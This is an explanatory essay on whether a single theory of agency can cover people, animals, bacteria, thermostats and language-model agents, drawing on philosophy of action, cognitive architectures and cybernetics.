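# Can one theory of agents cover humans, animals and machines?

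## What the question is, and the five cases used to test it

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and *agency* is the capacity that makes something an agent. Psychologists apply these words to people and animals, some biologists apply them to every living cell, and software engineers apply them to programs that book flights or repair code. Researchers disagree about what else a system needs to count as an agent. Some philosophers require beliefs and intentions, and some theorists of life require a metabolism.

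The question is whether the things on this list have enough in common for one theory to explain them, or whether they share only a name, as a river bank and a bank that lends money do.

Even within biology, researchers disagree about whether all organisms are agents. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act for one's own reasons, and thinks that all living organisms are genuine causes of what they do. The philosopher James DiFrisco objects that the word gets its meaning from how we talk about human intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that nobody has shown how to apply it to creatures that lack these. DiFrisco and Richard Gawne had already argued, in *Biological agency* (2025), that the case for agency in all organisms is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Sonia Sultan, a biologist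 whose work they criticised, replies that this kind of agency involves no conscious desire and that its existence is a testable hypothesis. Schellinck goes well beyond biology in *Common Agent Theory* (2026), proposing a single theory for people and digital agents.

Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it changes as needed to bring about or keep a particular outcome. A stone rolling downhill usually ends up in the valley, but a wall in its path will stop it, whereas a dog heading for the valley will go around the wall.

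### Five cases

Definitions of agency tend to look good on whatever example their author had in mind. Five cases that lie far apart make this harder.

The *thermostat* is the simplest case. It compares a room's temperature with a set point, say 20 degrees, and switches the boiler on when the room is colder and off when it is warm enough. This is basic feedback control, and the device does nothing else.

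*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by turning six to eight rigid filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell moves towards food by changing how often it tumbles, not by steering. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is increasing and more often while it is decreasing, so runs in a good direction last longer and the cell drifts towards the source. Where the concentration is level, the tumbling rate returns to its ordinary value. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* points out that the cell therefore responds to changes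 in concentration and not to the absolute amount. Detecting these changes takes a memory of a few seconds, which *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* traces to small chemical tags that one enzyme attaches to the cell's receptors and another removes.

A hungry *rat* in a laboratory box presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. The press looks the same whether the rat has learned that pressing brings food or is acting out of a habit that no longer depends on the food.

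A *person* planning a trip to Lisbon in June compares trains with flights, books in March, asks a neighbour to feed the cat, and makes a new plan if the airline goes on strike. Much of this happens months before the outcome it serves.

The last case is a *language-model agent*, software in which a large language model chooses actions in a loop, using tools and memory. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the code, edits a file and runs the tests, then uses any error messages to try again until the tests pass. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats such an agent as having four components (memory, tools, planning and control flow) and matches them to the parts of the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the components that a mind needs. For instance, it matches the agent's memory to human long-term memory, and its tools to perception and movement. Such matches suggest that a shared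 theory may be achievable, but they are weak evidence by themselves because two systems can have the same parts and work quite differently.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Some people are confident that the language-model agent is autonomous, and others are equally confident that it isn't. Much of the disagreement arises because "autonomous" has two meanings.

AI researchers usually use "autonomy" to mean *independence*, which is acting without outside direction. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and sort agents into five levels by the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. The same model, given the same research request, could consult the user at every turn or work alone to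 the end. A high score on a capability benchmark is therefore weak evidence of independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that evaluators should measure how much user involvement the agent requests.

Theorists of life usually use "autonomy" to mean *self-maintenance*, a system's continual production and repair of the parts and processes that keep it in existence. A bacterium, for example, makes its own membrane and enzymes, which in turn enable it to keep making them. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word in this sense. It follows the enactive school in cognitive science, which ties perception and thought to the activity by which organisms stay alive. Enactivists hold that an organism that must maintain itself has something at stake in what it encounters, because some things support its existence and others threaten it.

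Independence and self-maintenance can easily occur separately. A language-model agent that works on a codebase all night has a good deal of independence but no self-maintenance, since other people build the servers and pay for the electricity. An ox pulling a plough maintains itself but has little independence, since the driver decides where it goes.

In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo found the same confusion in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike systems by building them. They proposed separating behavioural autonomy, which is roughly independence, from constitutive autonomy, which is roughly self-maintenance. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) applies this distinction, attributing behavioural autonomy to self-driving cars and Mars rovers as well as organisms, but constitutive autonomy only to living systems. So "software agents are already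 autonomous" and "no machine is autonomous" can both be true, and it is better to name the property one means than to use the word "autonomous".

There is still a real disagreement about whether agency requires self-maintenance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes the view of Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that even the most minimal agent must regulate its dealings with its environment and maintain itself through its metabolism. By that standard, a bacterium qualifies as an agent and no artificial system does, however independent. Anyone who accepts this view has already ruled out a theory that covers both people and software.

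### The standard philosophical account

Philosophers of action mostly start with human beings who do things for reasons. The standard account grew out of work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. In its usual causal form, an intentional action is an event that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause in the right way and make reasonable from the agent's point of view. On this account, an agent is anything whose inner organisation makes such actions possible.

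Something you do unintentionally still counts as an action if the same event is intentional under another description. Suppose you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" to rule out cases like one Davidson imagined, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber intends to loosen his grip, and this intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. A suitable mental state has caused a suitable movement, but the climber has not acted. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

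Even with that problem unsolved, the account fits the traveller well. She wants to be in Lisbon by the tenth and believes that the Tuesday flight will get her there, so she forms an intention and buys the ticket. If she learns of a strike, that belief changes, and so does her behaviour. It is hard to explain a booking made in March for a journey in June without some inner representation of June. The account fits skilled activity less well. Drivers and jazz musicians respond to the moment without deliberating, and some philosophers conclude that mental representations play no part there. Defenders of the standard theory reply that it never required *conscious* deliberation, and that habits usually serve some longer-term intention, such as the driver's intention to reach a destination.

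The account fails more completely for the bacterium. Receptor chemistry explains why *E. coli* tumbles less when food is increasing, and a belief about food would add nothing to the explanation. The standard theory also requires that an agent be able to combine its contentful states as premises in reasoning about what to do. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and desires, which would exclude the rat as well as the bacterium. Others attribute beliefs and desires to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour, though it can be difficult to tell a desire for food from a simpler drive.

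We can either say that bacteria are not agents and stop there, or read the standard theory as an account of *intentional* agency, one important kind, and allow that simpler kinds exist. The second option seems preferable, if only because it lets the investigation continue. But we then have to explain what the simpler kinds are and what they share with the traveller.

### Okasha's range of concepts

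Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, has made a useful start by separating four concepts of agent already in use. The least demanding rests on the difference between what a thing does and what happens to it. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a rat that moves its paw towards a lever has done something, because the immediate cause of the movement lies inside the animal. If a scientist moves the paw instead, something has happened to the rat. By this measure hearts and mitochondria are agents too, since hearts beat and mitochondria make the cell's fuel. A species that goes extinct is not an agent, because extinction is only what happens to it when its members die.

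Intentional agency, as in the standard account, is at the far end. Okasha places two concepts between the two ends, one from AI and one from economics. The following table shows how all four concepts apply to the five cases.

| Concept | What it requires | Which of the five cases qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of the behaviour is internal | All five |
| Intelligent (AI) | The system senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response | All five |
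| Rational (economics) | Choices consistent enough that the system behaves as if it were maximising something | The person and the rat, so far as their choices are consistent; perhaps the language-model agent; the bacterium and thermostat doubtfully, since it is unclear that they choose |
| Intentional (philosophy) | Beliefs, desires and intentions cause the behaviour | The person; philosophers dispute the rat and the language-model agent |

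The economist's concept requires only that choices be consistent, whatever the psychology behind them. For example, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If all its choices are consistent in this way, an observer can give each option a number so that the animal always picks the option with the highest number. Researchers have tested for this consistency in rats, pigeons and insects.

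The table shows why it is hard to cover all five cases usefully with one concept. The first two concepts admit all five, but they also admit organelles and immune systems, and they leave out most of what is interesting about a person with a plan. The fourth accounts for planning but has only one undisputed member. Okasha also notes that biologists have two different reasons for wanting a concept of agency. Some think that organisms really are agents and that this sets them apart from their own organs and from species. Others find it helpful to treat organisms *as if* they were agents when explaining how their behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks the AI concept comes closest to serving the first group, but that none of the four is adequate, because none includes the autonomy (in the sense close to self-maintenance) that seems to distinguish a whole organism from its parts.

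### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how an observer might predict a chess computer's moves, and described three strategies, or stances. They are easier to see in the thermostat.

From the *physical stance*, you look at what the device is made of and apply the laws of nature. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools until it closes a circuit. From the *design stance*, you ignore the metal and assume that the thermostat works as its makers intended. If the dial is at 20, the boiler will come on when the room falls below 20 degrees. This is quicker, but it fails if the strip has rusted. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thermostat as a rational agent. You work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. It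 "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 17, so it will turn on the boiler.

We don't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat. Dennett saw in 1971 that it was the only practical stance for predicting a strong chess program, because even the program's designers could no longer follow the computation move by move. An opponent does best to predict the program's move by working out which move would be most rational.

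One worry is that the strategy works on anything. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it "wants" above all to stay there. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replies that the stance gives us no predictive power in this case that we did not already have. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition, which is that attributing beliefs and desires should group together behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and "it wants food" captures a pattern that a description of its chemistry would miss. The thermostat fares badly on this condition because its strip and switch already explain everything it does.

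Dennett changed his view of what a successful prediction establishes. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say that the systems it covers *really* have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour. By 1981 he held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and that the success of the strategy is an objective fact. He also held that there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and the human being at which real representation begins. Most defenders of the standard account disagree. They require a believer to have the right internal states, with the right contents, regardless of what an observer finds convenient.

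A theory of agents does not have to settle that quarrel at the outset, but it must not be based on more than the predictions show. Suppose you predict that the language-model agent will run the tests again because it "wants" them to pass, and it runs them. The agent may have an internal state that represents passing tests and guides each step, or it may just produce whatever usually comes next in records of programmers at work. The successful prediction fits both explanations equally well. It also does not show whether failure would be bad for the agent in any sense that does not depend on its user. Dennett warned that understanding the inside of a simple intentional system gives very little basis for understanding the inside of a complex one. If he is right, the intentional stance could work on all five cases for five different reasons.

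Someone who wants one theory for all five cases therefore has to decide first what would count as success, then choose a core model, draw the line between agent and surroundings, and explain where goals come from. They then need ways to test for goal pursuit and measure it. Finally, they have to try the theory on people, cells and language-model agents, where a theory made for one kind of agent is most likely to fail.

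## Deciding what would count as a unified theory

People who argue about a unified theory of agents often have different degrees of unification in mind. Someone who wants biologists and engineers to mean the same thing by "goal" is asking for much less than someone who wants one set of equations for bacteria and software. It helps to separate four kinds of unification, from weak to strong.

### Vocabulary, parts, mathematics and explanation

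The weakest kind of unified theory is a *shared vocabulary*. If psychologists, biologists and programmers define "action" and "environment" in the same way, they can read each other's work and see where they really disagree. This would be useful in a field where "autonomous" has two meanings, but shared definitions alone wouldn't teach us anything new about rats.

A *shared list of parts* goes further. It might include some form of perception, some memory and a way of choosing what to do, all of which every agent would have. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has proposed a common model that includes such a list. But one name can cover very different things. A bacterium's memory consists of chemical tags and lasts a few seconds, while the traveller can remember a holiday from ten years ago.

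*Shared mathematics* is stronger, because anyone can work out what follows from an equation and check it. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives an example from control theory, the study of feedback. A slime mould is a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route to food in a maze. It sends tubes down every path and then withdraws from the ones that lead nowhere. Let ρᵢ be the density of living material in tube segment *i*, and ρᵢ* the set point for that segment. The density then changes over time as follows:

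dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term pulls each segment towards its set point with strength α. The second spreads material between neighbouring segments at rate β. If we read ρ as temperature, the same equation describes a row of rooms that leak heat into each other, each with a heater that gives off more heat the colder its room gets. Any result that follows from the equation, such as how quickly a disturbance dies away, holds for both the rooms and the slime mould.

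The strongest kind is a *shared explanation* of why the systems behave as they do. It would have to identify the same kind of cause in the rooms and the slime mould, and the equation does not. The rooms have their set points because somebody turned a dial, which is not true of the slime mould. The equation also doesn't explain how the slime mould finds the short route. With fixed set points, it gives the same steady pattern from any starting state, so whatever picks out the short route must already be in the set points.

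### Three checks

A candidate theory should first cover the clear cases, such as people and rats. A theory meant for software must also cover language-model agents. Researchers disagree about whether bacteria and thermostats are agents, so a theory may include or exclude them if it gives a reason.

A unified theory should also exclude something, such as a rock. If everything is an agent, we learn nothing about a rat by calling it one. A theory on which agency comes in degrees can still meet this requirement if it puts the rock at the bottom of the scale and gives a reason.

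Finally, a finding about one kind of agent should yield a correct new prediction about another. Suppose rats trained in a certain way keep pressing a lever after they have lost interest in the food it delivers. A unified theory should predict what kind of training would make a software agent persist in the same way, and an experiment should confirm it. The prediction has to be new because known results are easy to redescribe in the theory's own terms. This is by far the hardest of the three checks. A theory that offers only a shared vocabulary can pass the other two but not this one, because definitions alone don't yield predictions.

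### The precedent: the Common Model of Cognition

Cognitive scientists have already tried to unify the study of one kind of agent, humans. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, complained that psychologists were accumulating experiments on separate phenomena without a theory to connect them. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he called for single systems that could each account for the whole range of human thought. Several groups built such systems, called cognitive architectures. These are programs with a fixed structure that researchers can use to model many tasks.

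In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a model of what three of these architectures (ACT-R, Soar and Sigma) had in common. It has five modules: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and long-term memory. Suppose the traveller gets an email about a strike. Perception delivers the news to working memory, which holds whatever she is currently dealing with. Long-term memory supplies the fact that trains also go to Lisbon. Procedural memory, which stores knowledge of what to do when, selects one action, such as opening the railway's website, and the motor module carries it out. What she then sees starts the next cycle. In the model, a cycle takes people about 50 milliseconds, so even a small decision takes many cycles.

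The model, which its authors first called a standard model of the mind, grew out of an agreement that began at a symposium in 2013. The organisers of a later symposium at AAAI (2018), an association of AI researchers, wanted a statement of the best current consensus that others could refine, and did not expect everyone to accept every detail. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord objected that the model had a glaring omission and questioned the standard of evidence for convergence. The concern about evidence is reasonable because the three architectures were not designed independently. Soar and ACT-R were both developed at Carnegie Mellon University, and Rosenbloom helped to create Soar before designing Sigma.

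Brain scans offer a more independent test. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues matched each module of the Common Model to a brain region and used scans of 200 people across seven tasks. Their method, Dynamic Causal Modeling, starts from a proposed wiring diagram and simulates how activity would spread through it during a task. It then adjusts the strength of the connections to bring the simulated signals close to the recorded ones, with a penalty for complexity. They compared the Common Model with six other wiring diagrams, three hierarchical and three with a central hub. The Common Model scored much higher than the others on every task and on all the tasks combined.

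Two further studies are consistent with this result. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, found that the Common Model also beat six alternatives on scans of people doing no task. Hake, Sibert and Stocco used a statistical method to infer a network from the task data without assuming the model's connections, and the resulting network shared many of them.

Steffen and Sibert give a reason for caution in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*. They repeated the comparison on 100 people doing a social task, and the Common Model again did best. They then tested, region by region, whether the simulated signal fitted better than a flat line at the region's average. It did so for perception in 94 people, working memory in 54, motor control in 45, procedural memory in 9 and long-term memory in 5. Only two people had a good fit in all five regions.

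The Common Model can outperform its rivals overall even when two of its five modules explain almost nothing about activity in their own regions. This does not refute the model, because its rivals fitted those regions poorly too, and none had a good fit for either region in more than ten people. Procedural memory also maps to the basal ganglia, which are small, deep in the brain and hard to scan. But the evidence for the connections to and from those two modules is much weaker than the model's overall result suggests.

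The Common Model clearly covers people and excludes rocks. It makes no claim about bacteria or thermostats, since its subject is human-like minds. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) keeps this restriction and adds a way for a system to reason about its own abilities and thought processes. The model partly passes the third check, because a structure drawn from computer programs led to a correct prediction about brains. However, researchers had designed those programs largely with human thought in mind, so the prediction was based on one description of people and tested against another.

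### Common Agent Theory

Jennifer Schellinck, a visiting professor at Carleton University in Canada, wants to do for agents what the Common Model does for human cognition. The university's *CAT Research Program* describes the aim as a "broad, minimalist theory" of how human, animal and digital agents behave and interact. The idea came partly from a simulation project called Human Exploitation Dynamics. Its researchers tried to describe the elements of a simulation without tying them to any particular technology, which led them to an increasingly abstract notion of an agent. Schellinck thinks that cognitive scientists have been developing much of the theory for some time without putting it in terms of agents, so part of the programme is to collect their work, reframe it and make it consistent.

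Under Schellinck's principles, there is no sharp line between agents and other objects. Anything can be more or less of an agent, depending on how much autonomy, identity and agency it has, and it need not be alive, intelligent or aware. An agent's internal processes allow it to act by itself, so a push from outside may have more than a direct effect. A thing can also become more or less of an agent over time. A seed, one of the proposed test cases, does very little in a packet and much more in warm, wet soil.

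The principles give every agent the default goal of continuing to exist as an agent. This goal belongs to the intentional stance, and an observer assigns it because it helps with prediction. Schellinck does not mean that a jellyfish or a computer program contains the goal or knows about it. The more of an agent something is, the better predictions based on this goal should work.

Schellinck applies this to a tornado. A tornado stays recognisable for a while, has an identity separate from the air around it, and changes constantly without being random. It is large and powerful enough to resist an attempt to destroy it, so an observer might find it useful to say that its goal is to continue existing. Schellinck admits that this may seem excessive, and concludes only that a tornado is further along the scale than a rock or a piece of cloth.

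The theory easily covers the clear cases, since its test cases range from people and single-celled organisms to toasters and chatbots, but its default goal fits some of them badly. For example, a language-model agent that fixes a bug and then exits has done its job, but an observer who assumed the default goal would have wrongly expected it to keep itself running. A more specific goal can presumably override the default, but the principles do not yet specify when.

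Excluding the rock is harder. Schellinck places it below the tornado, but that isn't enough, because we can't yet measure autonomy, identity or agency, or combine them into one score. This matters when we compare a tornado with a mountain. A tornado does not change course to avoid dying out, so its behaviour is not goal-directed. It resists only in the sense that it is big, and so does a mountain. The mountain ranks low because the principles also require an agent to be dynamic, not because it resists less.

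On the third check, nobody has yet used the theory to predict anything about one kind of agent from another. It is too early to expect such predictions, since Schellinck published the ideas in a single blog post in February 2026 and calls them preliminary. By late July, Schellinck's blog listed no later entry. So far, the theory consists of a shared vocabulary and a plan for something stronger.

### Franklin's sailors and voles

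Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, began a similar project thirty years earlier. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten definitions of an agent and found no general agreement. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, that it senses and acts on that environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and that its actions affect what it senses later.

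The conditions about time and later sensing rule out some programs that might otherwise count as agents. A payroll program is not an agent, although one could argue that it senses the hours people have worked and acts by issuing their pay. Its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then waits until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that corrects mistakes as someone types might be an agent. A rock is not, because it senses nothing.

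People, most animals, some robots and some programs qualify as agents. So do the bacterium and the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a consequence of having a definition at all. They also concede that the class is too large to be useful until researchers divide it by adding requirements such as learning or planning. Still, their definition passes the first two checks more clearly than Common Agent Theory does, because a reader can apply it to a new case and get an answer.

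*Cognitive agents architecture and theory (CAAT)* adds a theory to the definition. It treats cognition, including motivation and emotion, as the control structure that an autonomous agent constantly uses to select its next action. Franklin and Ferkin then applied this theory to an animal in *An Ontology for Comparative Cognition*. They started from a working program called IDA, which assigned sailors to new jobs at the end of a tour of duty. Its design followed global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness in which many specialised processes compete for attention and the winner's information goes out to all the others.

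Franklin and Ferkin imagine a male vole that turns a corner and finds scent marks. He identifies a receptive female and perhaps also a weasel, and recalls any earlier meeting with the same female. One group of processes competes to draw his attention to the chance to mate and another to the danger, and the stronger group wins. Its information then activates suitable behaviours, and the vole carries out one. The cycle takes about a fifth of a second.

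This is a real attempt at the third check, since a model taken from software leads to claims about animals. Franklin and Ferkin suggest that in various species a new cognitive cycle begins five to ten times a second, and that animals can store an event in long-term memory only after it has passed through a temporary memory that fades within hours. But they acknowledge that the model agrees with experiments only qualitatively, and that researchers couldn't test many of its hypotheses because scanners were too slow and implanted electrodes reached too few neurons.

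For now, the vole model fits whatever the vole does. If the vole approaches the female, that counts as a win for the mating group, and if it runs away, that counts as a win for the danger group. Testing the model would require measuring the strength of the two groups beforehand, which better instruments might make possible.

The definition also covers far more kinds of agent than the model does. A bacterium is an agent by the definition, but it has nothing like IDA's several memories or competition for attention. Franklin and Ferkin accept that the model may not suit animals without the necessary neural circuits. Any single theory involves the same trade-off, because the more kinds of agent it covers, the less there is to say about all of them.

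### Objections to the whole project

Hallgren argues that fields model agents differently because they use the models for different purposes, and doubts that the differences are a confusion to clear up. A control theorist would describe the slime mould as the feedback system discussed above. A developmental biologist would describe it as many regions that each sense their surroundings and coordinate with their neighbours, and a computer scientist as a search algorithm running in living material. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, since it has no working memory and does not represent its goals. Hallgren thinks each description suits certain predictions and none is simply wrong, and so compares the fields without trying to unify them.

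One analogy in the paper supports the other side. Hallgren likens the choice of model to a physicist's choice between kinetic theory, which deals with moving molecules, and thermodynamics, which deals with quantities such as heat and pressure. Physicists use whichever is convenient, but they can also derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Someone who wants a unified theory of agents can hope to connect the control theorist's description of slime mould with the biologist's in the same way.

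Hallgren's survey of six fields also hints at a common core. It is only illustrative, but it lists goal-directedness as necessary for agency in all six, memory in four, and the ability to model other minds in one. Some of that agreement may be only verbal, because evolutionary theorists use "goal" to mean reproductive fitness, while control engineers use it to mean a set point.

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that the concept of an agent may be holding AI research back. They object that researchers cannot agree on a definition, that properties such as intention are very hard to measure, and that the concept relies too much on how humans see themselves. They add that some formal definitions might even count soap bubbles as agents. In their view, a language model transforms large arrays of numbers,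 and saying that it "believes" or "plans" adds no mathematical detail and can hide the mechanism. They reserve full agency for living things that produce and maintain themselves. They would like AI researchers to pay more attention to world models, the dynamics of whole systems and how physical materials can compute.

The complaint about measurement is fair, and Common Agent Theory has no answer to it yet. The point about mechanism is weaker. Ions crossing nerve cell membranes explain a rat's lever press in much the same sense, but psychologists still learn something by asking whether the rat is pressing for the food. Talk of goals is useful if it lets us predict what a system will do when its usual route is blocked, and Gardner and Baulin concede that it is a helpful heuristic. Their argument is mainly about how to build AI, and even if engineers did better without the concept of an agent,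 we would still need to explain the behavior of rats and people.

A more radical objection comes from social science. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of an individual at all. They think people attribute it to one another and to things, in ways that vary with the observer and the social or legal setting. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". They also draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who prefer to ask when people begin to treat AI systems as agents. In one study, only some of the people who dealt with a chatbot saw it as an agent. Grammar can also give anthropologists a clue to whom speakers regard as an agent, because some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell".

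If this is right, it makes no sense to call one thing more of an agent than another, and Common Agent Theory's scale measures nothing. But all the evidence about attribution is compatible with the fact that a dog that meets a wall on its way to the valley goes around it, whether or not anyone calls the dog an agent. A judgment about agency may well depend on where the observer draws the boundary and which variables the observer tracks, but it can still be more than a matter of opinion, just as a speed is, even though it depends on what we measure it against.

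Timaite and Castelle make a stronger point about blame. They warn that a company can use talk of "agents" to shift responsibility for harm from itself to its product. A theory of goal pursuit doesn't justify this. It might show that a program was pursuing a goal when it deleted a customer's files, but who should answer for the damage is a social and legal question, and the people who built and released the program may still be responsible.

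## Choosing a core model: feedback or reward

A core model is the smallest description of an agent that the rest of a theory can build on. The two oldest candidates both come partly from engineering. On the *feedback* view, an agent compares how things are with how they should be and acts to reduce the difference. On the *reward* view, an agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time.

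### Purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of machines that reduce the difference between the present state and a desired one.

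Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful in the strict sense when an error controls it. The error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that we interpret as its goal. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock was built for a purpose but does not meet it, because its hands are not heading for any particular final position.

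Scientists had stopped talking about purpose mainly because it seemed to require a future event, such as hitting the ship, to cause an earlier one, such as turning the rudder. Explaining the turn by an error avoids this problem because the error already exists when the torpedo turns.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but they also describe a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its course on the way. The strike fits their claim only if aiming beforehand counts as feedback.

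The most impressive success of the 1943 account was a guess about people based on machines. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots back and forth, further each time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts how Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when they tried to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately named a condition that follows damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings further as it gets closer, and the water spills. Doctors already knew about this tremor, but Wiener had apparently inferred it from guided machines before he knew of it.

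### Is the goal the set point or the result?

A small calculation shows how feedback works and why its goals can be hard to read. Take a room with a heater that gives off more heat the colder the room gets, unlike the thermostat's on-off boiler. At each step the room loses 0.1 of the difference between its own temperature *T* and the outside temperature *O*. The heater adds 0.5 of the difference between *T* and a set point of 20°:

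T(next) = T − 0.1(T − O) + 0.5(20 − T)

The room settles when the gain equals the loss. When it is 10° outside, the room settles at 18.3°, where it loses 0.83° per step and the heater adds the same amount. When it is 0° outside, the room settles at 16.7°. A 10-degree drop outside cools the room by only 1.7 degrees because the heater doubles its output. Without the heater, the room would cool by the full 10 degrees.

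A stronger heater keeps the room closer to the target, up to a point. If it adds 1.5 times the difference, the room settles at 19.4° and 18.8° in the same two kinds of weather. But if it adds twice the difference (and can cool as well as heat), a room that is off its settling point moves to the other side of it at each step, 1.1 times as far away. The temperature swings keep growing, as the swings of the patient's hand do.

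It seems better to call 20° the goal, rather than the temperature at which the room settles, even though the room never reaches 20° in cold weather. If the goal were wherever the room settles, it would change with the weather and the heater could never miss it. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley would have a goal in the same sense. An observer who could not see the dial could still discover the 20° goal. The room settles at exactly the outside temperature only when it is 20° outside, because that is the only time the heater has nothing to do.

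Engineers often remove this shortfall with integral control, which keeps raising the heater's output as long as any error remains. The room then settles at 20° in any weather the heater is powerful enough to handle. With the simpler heater, anyone who infers the goal from the final temperature gets the wrong number. Biologists usually have to infer an animal's goal from the result, because animals have no dial that shows it.

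### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 account was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that under the account's definition of behaviour, even a motionless object is behaving if other things move around it.

Taylor's better-known examples concern purpose. Before giving their strict definition, Rosenblueth and colleagues had loosely described a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else. As Nahas reports the argument, this description would make a clock purposeful if it happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, and a roulette wheel purposeful if someone added a weight to it. Taylor also argued that many goals are not objects in the surroundings. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, and if there was no Grail, it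 could not have guided them. Even a torpedo's goal should be the ship's destruction, which has not happened yet, rather than the ship itself.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor had objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. If a car follows a man down a road to run him over, they asked, what important difference does it make to the analysis whether a human or a set of sensors and controls is steering?

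Their strict definition excludes the stopped clock because no error controls it. If you moved its hands to half past eleven, they would stay there, whereas a torpedo knocked off course turns back. The Grail is a real problem for anyone who refuses to look inside the agent, because if nothing in the knights' surroundings corresponds to the goal, whatever guides them must be in the knights. The heater works the same way. There is no room at 20° yet to send it a signal, so it compares a thermometer reading with a setting in its own controls.

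### Putting the standard inside the agent

In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a unit of behaviour with its own internal standard, the *test-operate-test-exit* loop. Their example, in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, is hammering a nail. You test whether the nail sticks up. If it does, you hit it and test again, and you stop when the head is flush with the wood. They meant the loop to replace the reflex, in which a stimulus sets off a response. A loop can contain other loops. Hitting the nail, for example, involves lifting the hammer until it is high enough and then bringing it down.

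The loop describes the language-model agent's bug-fixing almost literally, but most of the difficulty is in the "operate" step. Hitting a nail is nearly always the right way to drive it in, but an agent fixing a failing test has to choose among thousands of possible edits, and the loop by itself contains no rule for making that choice.

William Powers changed the account of what an agent controls. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) argues that organisms control what they perceive, not the movements they make. In an example in the computer magazine *Byte* (1979), a man drives along a straight road on a gusty day. The wind keeps changing, so he has to keep adjusting the steering, but the position of the road as he sees it through the windscreen hardly changes.

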